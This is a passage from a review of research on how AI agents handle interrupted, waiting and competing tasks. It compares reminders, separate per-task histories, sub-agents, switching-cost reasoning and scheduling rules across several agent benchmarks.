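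An agent may not record the details it will need for that step. Hunt and colleagues had a small model write itself a note partway through a simulated job of moving database tables, then resume from the note alone. When the model chose what to write, it could answer four questions about the job after 200 tables in only 1 of 20 runs. It usually failed because it had left out how many tables it had moved. With a checklist of the four facts to record, it succeeded in all 20 runs. A note with little more than "waiting for the migration job to finish" never worked.

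The reminder should also give the time left, which seems to work better than repeating the deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job contract with a limit of four to six minutes. Agents using GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal 4% of the time when they learned the limit only at the start, and 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. In a later batch, repeating the total limit raised the rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, while showing the time left raised it to 23.0%. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off barely changed. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a plain instruction to act with urgency led to even more deals than showing the time left, though urging an agent to hurry could easily cause more false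 alarms in other settings.

For a task with several steps, a reminder is more useful if it shows how much time the agent has left to start. Gemini took five days to go from its inquiry to an approved solution. At that pace, it had to inquire by day 17 to meet the deadline on day 22. A reminder on day 15 showing "7 days left" would have made the task look less urgent than it was, because Gemini had only two days left to inquire.

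Finally, the reminder should establish *whether the reason for waiting still holds*. A date alone may not prompt the agent to check. Nakayashiki showed models the date of the latest record behind each note, but this did little to change which notes they checked. A one-sentence rule to prefer notes that state a limit on something the agent might do worked far better. It may also help to spell out what has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information invalidates an old memory, and the best model scored only 55.2%.

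On day 24 of the rent review, a reminder with all three parts might look like this:

```
Rent review | unresolved
next: look up the procedure again and resubmit (allowed)
time left: 2 days
waiting for: companion record | required by: nothing on file
```

Ordinary code could fill in the time. It could also fill in the last field if the agent had to cite a source for each reason it recorded for waiting, because a guess would have no source. Resubmitting might have failed again, but it would have given Qwen a new response to work from. Nobody has tested a reminder that combines all three parts.

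## Does giving each task its own history work better than reminding?

A scaffold can remove text instead of adding a reminder, so that an agent returning to a task sees only that task's history and state. An agent that returned to the toner task after entering 17 receipts would see the user's request with its $60 limit, the agent's email to the supplier and the supplier's reply. It would be unlikely to mistake an amount on a receipt for the price of a cartridge, because the receipts wouldn't be in its context.

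### The Resumption Context Manager

Chang and colleagues built a system of this kind for Switch-SWE, their test of coding agents that leave one repair for four others and then return. The Resumption Context Manager is a plug-in for OpenCode. It keeps the stored conversation intact and changes only what the model sees on each call:

1. *Assign the request.* When the user sends a request, an extra model call compares it with a list of known tasks and the user's earlier messages. The extra call looks at the goal, any file paths and any names from the code, then assigns the request to one or more existing tasks or opens a new one.
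2. *Select the history.* The plug-in stores each request together with the actions and tool results that followed it. It shows the model the groups that belong to the current task and to any related task, along with shared instructions and anything it couldn't assign.
3. *Keep everything when unsure.* If confidence in the assignment is below 0.8, the model sees the full available history.
4. *Add a state record.* The record lists the task's goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and open questions. The user's requests and the latest exchanges stay word for word. Older actions and results drop out only if the record covers them.
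5. *Update the record.* As the agent completes work, another model call revises the record. It separates what the user required, what a tool showed and what the agent merely claimed, and it links constraints and progress to the messages they came from.

The separation in the last step might have helped with the Click repair. If a record had listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's mistaken belief about the existing code as the agent's own claim, the agent would have had a reason to check it later. The links resemble those CORAL's designers suggested adding to saved facts.

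Chang and colleagues tested history selection alone, then history selection together with the state record. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Near interruptions are repairs in a shared folder, and far interruptions are repairs elsewhere in the project.

| Model and version | Uninterrupted | Switched | Switched, near | Switched, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no plug-in | 46.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 29.0% |
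| With selection | 45.5% | 42.5% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| With selection and record | 46.0% | 47.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5.3, no plug-in | 49.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| With selection | 49.5% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| With selection and record | 49.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 48.0% |

With both parts of the plug-in, the resumption gap nearly disappears. DeepSeek solved 31 more switched tasks than it did without the plug-in, far too many to attribute to chance. GLM-5.3 solved 11 more, but that improvement is less certain.

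Most of the improvement comes from selection. With the record, DeepSeek completed nine more tasks and GLM-5.3 completed four more, but each task was run only once, so either gain could be due to chance. If the record does help, it seems to help only agents returning to a task after an interruption, since it added at most half a point in uninterrupted sessions.

The plug-in helped most after far interruptions, but DeepSeek also gained 12 points after near ones. Chang and colleagues had suggested that an agent learns something useful about the code from nearby repairs. Hiding those repairs evidently helped DeepSeek more than it hurt, unless the plug-in kept some of them as related history.

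This is the best evidence for separate histories, but it covers only two models, one scaffold and one kind of work. The test also made it easy to assign requests to tasks, because every request named the folder to work in. A user who writes "try the other one again" gives the plug-in much less information about which task they mean. Tian and colleagues built a different system with separate contexts, and they report that short follow-ups full of pronouns can force it to ask the user which task they mean, at least in the first turn or two.

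### What it costs

The extra calls use the same model as the coding work by default. Chang and colleagues count them towards each run's time limit and token use, but don't publish the totals for runs with the plug-in. The plug-in could raise or lower those totals, since it adds calls but shortens the context that the agent rereads on every step.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated the possible savings in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. They had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on in recorded runs, then calculated how many input tokens each run would have used if every call had carried only those steps. This would have saved 8% of input tokens in the shortest runs and 33% in the longest. The estimate is optimistic because a recorded agent can't look for information that the new context leaves out.

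Park and colleagues also tested a cruder method that periodically replaced a stretch of finished work with a short summary. In live runs of GPT-6 Luna on 100 coding tasks, this cut the text reread from the provider's cache by 25%, but the agent made 9% more tool calls. The researchers attribute the extra calls to the agent recovering information that the summaries had dropped. The total cost fell by only 6% to 8%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

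### Forty-six office tasks in one session

*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, tested a much heavier load than five unfinished repairs. The team took 46 office tasks from an existing benchmark, OSWorld. Of these, 11 use Excel, nine use Word, seven use PowerPoint, and 19 use several applications. The researchers put between 12 and 46 of the tasks into a single session, with a six-hour limit regardless of the number.

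The researchers tested three agents that operate a computer through its screen, first alone and then inside CORPGEN, the scaffold they designed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | 12 tasks | 23 tasks | 35 tasks | 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| UFO2 in CORPGEN | 8.3% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
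| The same in CORPGEN | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Hierarchical version of computer-use-preview | 25.0% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| The same in CORPGEN | 25.0% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 17.4% |

As the unaided computer-use-preview agent was given more tasks, the percentage it finished fell but the number did not: it finished two tasks out of 12, three out of 23, four out of 35 and four out of 46. Jaye and colleagues call the decline of the unaided agents catastrophic. A falling percentage could mean that the tasks interfered with one another, but it could equally mean that the agent ran out of time or could only do a handful of the tasks anyway.

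CORPGEN made no difference when agents had 12 tasks but helped all three agents when they had 46. This would be expected if it protects agents from overload, though the largest gain at full load was only three or four tasks.

The scaffold divides a simulated working day into cycles. In each cycle, the agent retrieves notes, picks a task from its daily plan, works on it and saves a summary, so it switches tasks only between cycles. The agent derives the plan of 6 to 12 tasks from monthly goals, although the experiments covered only one day. After three failed attempts at a task, it moves on.

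Memory has three layers. Working memory holds the state of the current task and resets every cycle. Structured long-term memory holds plans, summaries of actions and reflections. Semantic memory lets the agent search older material by meaning. At the start of each cycle, the scaffold puts a few entries back into working memory, favouring those that are recent, are marked important (such as failures and changes of plan), or seem relevant. If the context grows past 4,000 tokens, the scaffold keeps tool calls, errors and changes to tasks or plans word for word and condenses the rest.

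CORPGEN isolates work mainly by giving web research and the operation of applications to separate agents, which return only their results. This keeps hundreds of clicks out of the main agent's context, but it separates kinds of work rather than tasks. Jaye and colleagues illustrate the danger of mix-ups with an agent that has to "update the Q4 spreadsheet" while a sales report and an engineering report are both in progress. In CORPGEN, one main agent would still be responsible for both reports. Resetting its working memory helps to separate them, but the entries restored afterward can come from any task.

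The researchers added the parts to UFO2 one after another to see which mattered. In these runs, each application had one session containing all of its tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Version | Excel (11) | Word (9) | PowerPoint (7) | Several (19) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plus planning layer and context management | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
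| Plus tools for planning and tracking tasks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Plus learning from past successes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Jaye and colleagues credit the last step with the largest gain. When the agent completes a task, the scaffold saves a short version of what the agent did and shows it as an example when a similar task comes up in the same application. This is closer to the worked example that helped small models in AsyncTool than to either isolation or reminding.

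The researchers never tested isolation by itself. The task-tracking tools, the closest thing here to a to-do list, added nothing to the total.

The paper's headline result, a 3.5-fold improvement from 4.3% to 15.2%, means that the agent finished seven of the 46 tasks instead of two in these per-application sessions. With all 46 tasks in one session, the same agent went from two to four. In another comparison, apparently with the same per-application sessions, UFO2 alone finished five. Because the system can finish two tasks on one occasion and five on another, differences of two or three tasks are too small to rank its components.

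### Dividing one task by subgoal

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea earlier, within a single task. The model writes down a subgoal before it acts. Once it judges that it has met the subgoal, a summary replaces the detailed record of how it did so. The model can still retrieve the details of an earlier subgoal, for instance to find out why it failed.

Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on five kinds of puzzle and simulation, including stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing a tyre. The average success rate doubled from 21% to 42%, and the context held 35% less text. Success at changing a tyre rose from 10% to 60%, but success at moving objects between rooms stayed at 50%.

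In one comparison, writing subgoals while keeping the whole history visible raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, and hiding the finished parts of the history added another 20. A stated subgoal works a little like a reminder of what to do next, so reminding and hiding both seem to have helped.

The benefit of hiding history may not extend to stronger models. Wang, Jin and colleagues, in *LightWM*, tested HiAgent on the household chores of ALFWorld, along with a system of their own:

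| What the model sees | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6.2% | 57.9% | 78.6% |
| HiAgent | 24.8% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| LightWM | 91.0% | 82.8% | 94.5% |

HiAgent helped the smallest model, which could barely use a full history, but lowered Gemini's success rate by almost 23 points. It used about a quarter as many tokens with Gemini, so someone might still accept the lower success rate for cheap, repeatable work.

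LightWM also hides the history, yet it did best with every model. It keeps a record with fixed fields, such as the current goal and the facts needed for it, and lets the model change only some of them. The comparison favours LightWM somewhat, because it also supplies prepared lists of suitable actions. But even without those lists or the limits on changing the record, Qwen3-4B succeeded 69.7% of the time. Apparently, how well the remaining record describes the task matters more than whether the scaffold hides the rest. This also fits Chang and colleagues' decision to keep the user's requests word for word.

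### Separate workers

A more thorough way to separate histories is to give each piece of work to its own agent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once alone and once with permission to create parallel sub-agents. Codex used GPT-5.4, Claude Code used Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code used Kimi K3. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent fully solved alone and with sub-agents.

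| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 single repairs) | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero (150 translations into another programming language) | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo (26 projects built from a description) | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| LoopsBench (28 long series of linked jobs) | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

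On a fifth benchmark, no agent fully solved any of the 50 tasks either way.

Sub-agents mostly helped on large projects and made no difference or did harm on small repairs. The gains come from few tasks. On LoopsBench, for example, Claude Code improved by four tasks out of 28. Over all 354 tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code did significantly worse with sub-agents, while Codex's small improvement could be chance. Runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens and usually took longer, even though the sub-agents worked in parallel.

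These results don't measure the effect of separate histories alone, because the agents also had to divide the work, wait for one another and combine the results under the same time limit. In one run, Kimi Code had 20 sub-agents write the commands of a program for handling genetic sequences. The main agent waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the task had a 40-minute limit, so it never checked or combined what they had written. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

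How an agent divides the work can matter more than whether it divides it. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to build a server that runs a language model and scored them by the server's income per GPU-hour. Requiring the agents to use sub-agents raised Claude Opus 5.5's income from $7.31 to $10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt the engine, but with sub-agents it handed out small patches to the existing design. Its main agent also used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination, and it completed only 8 full test runs, compared with 21 alone. When sub-agents were optional, neither model created any.

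### When tasks need each other's facts

Isolation hides useful text along with the distracting text. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a sub-agent can't see the main agent's context. The main agent therefore has to repeat whatever the sub-agent will need, but it can repeat only what it recognizes as relevant. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, Kimi Code had one sub-agent write a function that reports a file's permissions and another write tests for the same project. The function returned a whole number, but the tests expected text such as "755". Both choices were reasonable, but neither sub-agent could see the other's. The main agent found nine failures when it first ran the combined tests.

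Tian and colleagues describe a similar clash in Jinja2, a library for generating web pages. Two separate workers were each asked to add an option to the same function. Each worker's version passed its own tests, but merging them overwrote the first version with the second. In the researchers' own system, ordinary code detects when two tasks touch the same part of a program and alerts the agent, which can then read the other task's work. With that alert, the agent wrote one function with both options. The system also tests each merge before accepting it. Over three runs, it completed 63% of such conflicting pairs, compared with 33% for the workers that couldn't see each other's work. The comparison used only ten distinct pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

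Selective reading also helped in the sessions where a warning not to modify code could block another task's edits. One task in these sessions was to report on coding work that was still under way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handled 4 of the 12 sessions correctly with everything in one context, and 11 with a separate context that could read the coding task but not change it. Complete isolation wouldn't have worked, because the report was about the coding task.

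Giving each task its own history may help little when the tasks are unrelated. Tian and colleagues gave DeepSeek 30 pairs of everyday errands in different apps. It completed 28 pairs in one shared session and 27 with a separate context for each errand. A third arrangement, in which a coordinating model reads every message and writes instructions for separate workers, completed only 23. On 60 harder sessions, separate contexts raised DeepSeek's success from 70% to 80%, but Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna did slightly better with everything in one session.

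*When to Use Subagents* (2026) concludes that separate agents suit work whose parts have few connections, while one agent often handles tightly connected work better. That is sensible advice for dividing one large job. When tasks are independent, hiding the other tasks from an agent also does less harm, but the errands suggest that it may not help much either if the tasks are short.

### Knowing that other work is pending

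Giving each task its own history helps an agent once it has returned to a task, while a reminder can get it to return. Nobody has compared the two on the same set of tasks. The closest evidence is an ablation by Chang and colleagues, in which hiding other tasks' history improved performance more than adding a record of the current task. But each request specified which task to work on, so the agents didn't have to remember to return to one.

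Without those requests, isolation could make neglect worse. The Resumption Context Manager records each task's pending work but shows the record only when that task comes up. If the toner supplier replied while the agent was entering receipts, the note to read the reply would be hidden along with the rest of the toner history. The agent would see no sign of unfinished toner work and might stop after entering the receipts.

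Work can also go missing between agents with separate histories. The main agent still has to keep track of the work, and it doesn't always do so. Li and colleagues found 804 coordination failures in 650 of their 1,062 runs with sub-agents. In 16 cases, the main agent never assigned some of the work. In one of these, five sub-agents wrote the parsers, documentation, examples and other parts of a project, but none of them wrote its core module, and the result passed none of the official tests. In 42 cases, a sub-agent failed and no other agent took over its work, and in 13 the main agent left a finished result unused.

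One long task can also keep an agent from finishing the others. Tian and colleagues sent agents a new request about every 12 seconds. One version of the agent could hand work to sub-agents but was not instructed to. In one stream of 20 tasks, its main agent spent more than 12 minutes on a single turn of coding. It finished all three coding tasks but none of the 17 short errands waiting.

A scaffold could guard against this by separating the histories but sharing a short ledger. While the agent worked on the receipts, its context might contain the full history of the expense report and these lines:

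```
Other tasks
Toner  | waiting for supplier
Agenda | waiting for 16:00
```

If the supplier replied and the agent switched to the toner task, the scaffold would load the toner history and shorten the expense report's history to one line. The agent's context would always list its other tasks without including their details.

The ledger would have to appear in the context, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 neglected their waiting jobs in AOS-Bench even though they could look them up.

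## When is switching tasks worth its cost?

An agent that can see its other tasks still has to decide whether to leave the current one for them. Leaving pays if

gain from switching > cost of re-reading + (chance of failing to resume × value of the task left behind)

The gain is what the agent saves or earns by switching now instead of later. The cost of re-reading covers both picking up the new task and getting back into the old one. The chance of failing to resume includes only the extra chance of failure from leaving, since the agent might have failed at the task anyway.

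The numbers below are invented. Value is measured in minutes, and a minute of the agent's time counts the same as a minute of the user's. The toner errand is worth 20 minutes and the expense report is worth 60. Each departure adds 1 minute of re-reading and makes the agent 5 percentage points more likely to fail at the task it left.

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toner supplier will take 40 minutes to reply, and there are receipts to enter | 40 | 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 | Yes |
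| The expense website takes 2 minutes to save a receipt, and another task is ready | 2 | 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 | No |
| Halfway through the receipts, the user needs a file (worth 30 minutes) for a meeting that is about to start | 30 | 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 | Yes |
| The user needs the same file tomorrow | 0 | 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 | No |

In the last case the file is still worth 30 minutes, but the agent can fetch it after the receipts, so switching now gains nothing.

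The 5 points are a guess, but probably a reasonable one. The average resumption gap in Switch-SWE was 11.5 points over a median of three returns, or about 4 points per return if the loss were spread evenly.

The answer for the short wait depends heavily on this guess. If leaving added only 1 percentage point to the chance of failure, the time lost by switching would fall to 1.6 minutes, and the 2-minute wait would be worth using. A scaffold that makes resuming more reliable, for example by giving each task its own history, makes shorter waits worth filling. The shortest wait worth filling therefore varies between agents.

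### How reminders and rules distort the choice

A reminder can improve the decision if it contains new information, such as the supplier's reply or a changed deadline. A heartbeat often contains none, so it leaves both sides of the inequality unchanged and only makes the other task more prominent. Suppose a heartbeat mentions the toner when the agent has one receipt left. Waiting three minutes to order the cartridge would do no harm, but switching now would put a nearly finished expense report at risk. The false alarms that followed heartbeats in PM-Bench suggest that models don't reliably ignore such prompts.

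Conversely, an agent that must always finish its current task before starting another would wait out the supplier's 40-minute delay to avoid losing 2 minutes by switching.

A third option, for waits too short to justify a switch, is to keep planning the same task. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes a method in which the agent drafts plans while a tool is running, then combines them when the result arrives. Because the agent never leaves the task, it has nothing to re-read. The gain is presumably smaller than that from spending 40 minutes finishing receipts, but that hardly matters for a 2-minute wait.

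### Interleaving too eagerly

Some tasks are ruined if the agent returns to them late. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested selective reminders, built a cooking simulation called Recipe2Plan to test agents on such tasks. An agent cooks two dishes at once and tries to finish as soon as possible. Each recipe has about 13 steps, of which roughly three run unattended. About three pairs of steps have a time limit between them, usually a few minutes.

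One of the recipes is for vada, a fried snack. The cook has to heat oil for 5 minutes and start frying within 5 minutes of the oil being hot. Before frying, the cook has to blend, slice, mix and shape the ingredients, which takes 24 minutes of hands-on work according to the recipe. GPT-4o started heating the oil at the beginning because it could do other things in the meantime. The oil was hot at minute 5, but the ingredients couldn't be ready to fry before minute 24. An agent working straight through the preparation should turn on the heat between minutes 14 and 19.

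Wu and colleagues ran 65 pairs of recipes with and without the time limits. The table shows how often the agent finished both dishes.

| Model | Without time limits | With time limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open-weight) | 80.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (open-weight) | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 72.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.0% | 3.1% |
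| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1% | 1.5% |

The drop is so large partly because the researchers picked pairs in which a greedy plan would probably break a limit. A single broken limit ended the run, whereas the agent could recover from most other mistakes. A greedy plan would rarely have such serious consequences in everyday errands.

There is good evidence that overlapping steps too readily was part of the problem. Wu and colleagues compared the time each agent saved by overlapping steps with the time a reference plan saved by the same stage. GPT-4o saved 78% as much as the reference plan when there were no time limits and 110% as much when there were, so under time limits it overlapped steps more than a plan that worked.

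The researchers then told GPT-4o not to rush, to put the time limits first and to cook the dishes one by one. Its success rate rose from 27.7% (18 pairs) to 49.2% (32 pairs). The 27.7% is higher than the figure in the table because both versions of this test spelled out which steps depended on which. This is one of the few direct tests of telling an agent what to prioritise. GPT-4o still failed on about half the pairs, even though it had been told not to interleave dishes. It can also break a time limit within a single recipe, for instance by melting the butter long before the potato is ready.

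Listing the steps the agent could start at each moment helped much less. With the list, GPT-4o chose more valid steps, but its success rate barely improved. For example, heating the oil was a valid step at minute 0, but starting it then ruined the dish. The task ledger described earlier marks items as "ready" in the same way, so it would have the same weakness for any task with this kind of limit. For those tasks, it would also need to show the latest time the next step can start, or the earliest time at which starting is safe.

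Asking models for faster plans made the plans worse. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini whether 18 working plans could be made faster. Only 10 still worked after GPT-4o revised them and only 8 after o1-mini did, and those that still worked were slightly less efficient on average than before.

### Tasks with delays

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simulated kitchen, but its difficulty comes from delays. Meat takes time to cook and a pot takes time to fill, so a good cook puts the patty on the stove before cutting the lettuce. The agent has to finish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with them. Qwen2-72B, the best of the open-weight models, completed 7% and 2%.

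Besides the delays, the second set of tasks has longer recipes and more equipment. For three of the recipes, the researchers made a fairer comparison by setting the cooking time to zero. GPT-4o then succeeded in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 when the food took time to cook. The delays evidently lowered the success rate, but by much less than the difference between the headline figures.

In 53% of the failed runs with delays, the main cause was that the agent broke a rule, not that it scheduled tasks badly. The rule allowed only one item at a station, and the agent broke it by, for example, stacking one onion on another to cut it.

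Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 16% of the time when it started the slow steps first, compared with 6% otherwise. The overall rate was 11%, so the two groups must have been about the same size, with roughly eight successes in one and three in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance. The agent also chose the order itself, without being instructed to start the slow steps first, so it may have done so mainly in runs where it understood the task better.

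A prompt with more detail about the rules raised the agent's success on three tasks from 30% to 40%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a separate trial, repeating the rules before every action sometimes made the agent less efficient. In one run, it needed a stove for some chicken, but all the stoves were occupied. It picked up some bread to free a stove, then put the bread back to free its hands because it could hold only one item. It kept repeating these two actions, each of which followed a rule it had just read, and never cooked the chicken.

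Newer models are better at this kind of planning. In *ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote out a complete plan for a kitchen with one to three cooks. GPT-5 succeeded 65% of the time on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 45%, while people succeeded every time. But in a simpler version that left out movement around the kitchen and required only deciding who should do what and when, the best models came within 1% to 7% of the shortest possible time. Working out a good order may no longer be the hard part, at least when the model has a clean list of steps and durations, which real errands seldom provide.

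### Speed against completion

Office tools involve a similar trade-off. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TPS-Bench*, gave agents 200 requests that each combine several smaller jobs, such as checking the dates of upcoming holidays, recommending a destination and arranging a hotel. The agent can call several tools at once or wait for each result before making the next call. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged what share of the smaller jobs the agent had completed. These are the results on the harder half of the benchmark:

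| Model | Jobs completed | Rounds of tool calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7% | 35.0 | 218 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0% | 6.0 | 343 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7% | 3.1 | 226 s |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.3% | 19.7 | 217 s |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 2.5 | 77 s |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4% | 1.1 | 171 s |

Xu and colleagues contrast GLM-4.5, which worked step by step and completed the most, with GPT-4o, which made its calls in parallel and finished in about a third of the time. QwQ-32B went further and often sent all its calls at once, including ones that needed another call's output. Across the whole table, though, models that took more rounds didn't always complete more. Kimi-K2 took six times as many rounds as Qwen3-32B and completed less.

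The better evidence comes from running the same model with both parallel and sequential calls. GLM-4.5 completed 63.1% of the jobs with parallel calls and 71.8% with sequential ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds in sequential work give a model more chances to notice which jobs depend on others. Working sequentially also took longer, increasing DeepSeek-R1's average time by 17%, from 362 to 424 seconds.

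Training may be able to improve both completion and speed. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 100 requests and rewarded it for completing jobs and for working in parallel. The share of jobs it completed rose from 26.8% to 33.1%, and its time fell from 42 seconds to 36. Better scheduling probably doesn't explain most of this, because the model also became much better at choosing tools and wrote less than half as much text, while the number of rounds only fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

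### When leaving for good is right

In the cases so far, the agent intended to return to the task it left, but sometimes it should abandon a task altogether. People are known to stick with tasks too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a game that psychologists designed to study this.

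The player has to fill fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish, one kind per net, and earns a point for each full net. On each turn the game offers a different amount of each animal. Choosing the same animal again adds to the net, while choosing another one empties it first. The amounts offered change gradually and sometimes jump, so a player who is halfway through a net of crab may do better to throw the crab away and start on octopus. In terms of the inequality, the player is certain to lose the progress on the current net, but switching can still be correct because the new offer fills a net so much faster.

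The researchers calculated each player's indifference point, which is how much better leaving had to be before the player was as likely to leave as to stay. A perfect player has an indifference point of 0. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative one means it leaves too soon. The researchers ran each model 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best option chosen after leaving |
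|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B (open-weight) | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched animals in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. It also filled fewer nets than people did.

Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, left too readily and did by far the worst of the models in the table. GPT-5 held on longer than people but filled only two fewer nets. In a game where leaving destroys the progress, leaving too soon may do more harm than staying too long. But Centaur also played erratically and often gave invalid answers, so its switching doesn't fully explain its poor result.

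Qwen3-32B stayed with its current task about as long as people did but filled 4.5 fewer nets, probably because it chose worse when it left. Knowing when to leave and knowing where to go next seem to be partly separate abilities. A reminder that only makes an agent more willing to leave its current task would, at best, help it decide when to leave.

### Ways of setting priorities

A scaffold can leave these choices to the model or impose a rule. The table shows five approaches to the three errands, starting at 2 p.m.

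| Approach | What happens to the errands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | The agent waits for the supplier, orders the toner, then starts the receipts | Close variants tested on agents |
| Earliest deadline first | The agenda ranks first, although the agent can't send it until 4 p.m. | A deadline-based rule compared with a model in one simulation |
| Longest unattended step first | The agent emails the supplier, then enters receipts during the wait | Tested on agents that had to make the plan themselves |
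| Model's own judgement | Varies from run to run | Tested widely on agents |
| Separate scheduler | Software picks the next task | Tested as part of larger systems |

*Order of arrival* is safe but slow. In the earlier timeline, the supplier replied at 2:45 and the receipts took about 140 minutes. An agent that waited for the reply before starting the receipts would finish them just after 5 p.m. and send the agenda an hour late. The one-by-one instruction in Recipe2Plan is similar to this rule, and it helped because those tasks penalized delays between steps more than a late finish.

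*Earliest deadline first* needs a check that the task is ready, or the agenda would block everything else for two hours. Ignoring deadlines is also risky. *EdgePace* (2026) reports that on devices running a language model in the background of other programs, doing the shortest job first left 15.6% of the other programs' deadlines unmet. The experiment scheduled computing work, not an agent's errands, but in either setting this rule would put off a long job even if its deadline were close.

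*Longest unattended step first* suits the errands well. Written as ordinary code, it also solved all 65 recipe pairs in Recipe2Plan. The code sorts the unattended steps from longest to shortest, schedules whatever each one requires, and backtracks when a step would break a limit. However, the code had the correct durations and dependencies, and Wu and colleagues used it to help select the pairs. GPT-4 did badly in TimeArena when it had to make this kind of plan itself. Neither study tried the obvious next step of having the code make the schedule and the agent carry it out.

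Most of these benchmarks, including the slow-tool tests by Shi and colleagues, measure the model's own judgement. The results above suggest that this judgement is usable when tasks can safely wait and poor when they can't, though nearly all of those results come from models at least a generation old.

*Separate schedulers* vary a lot in what they schedule. CORPGEN's daily plan chooses among whole office tasks, but its developers didn't test that part alone. Other schedulers work at a lower level and decide whose request the machine handles next. *AgentRM* (2026) has three queues, for users' messages, work that agents handed to sub-agents, and background jobs. It periodically moves long-running tasks back up so that they eventually get a turn. *Agent.xpu* (2025) lets urgent requests interrupt background ones, and it resumes a paused request first once that request has waited past a set limit.

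That last rule could also be useful for an agent's tasks, because it guarantees that an interrupted task comes up again without reminding the agent every few minutes. This is only a proposal, since these systems use the rule to share out computing time, which doesn't show whether it would help an agent finish more of its tasks.

A scheduler could also follow a fixed rule most of the time and call a model only when something unusual happens. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) provides some support for this with a simulation of computing jobs for self-driving vehicles. With a steady load, a simple deadline-based rule was close to optimal and a language model couldn't improve on it. When a surge of safety-critical jobs arrived partway through, the model did significantly better than the rule, although the gain was modest and the experiment used only a lightweight model.
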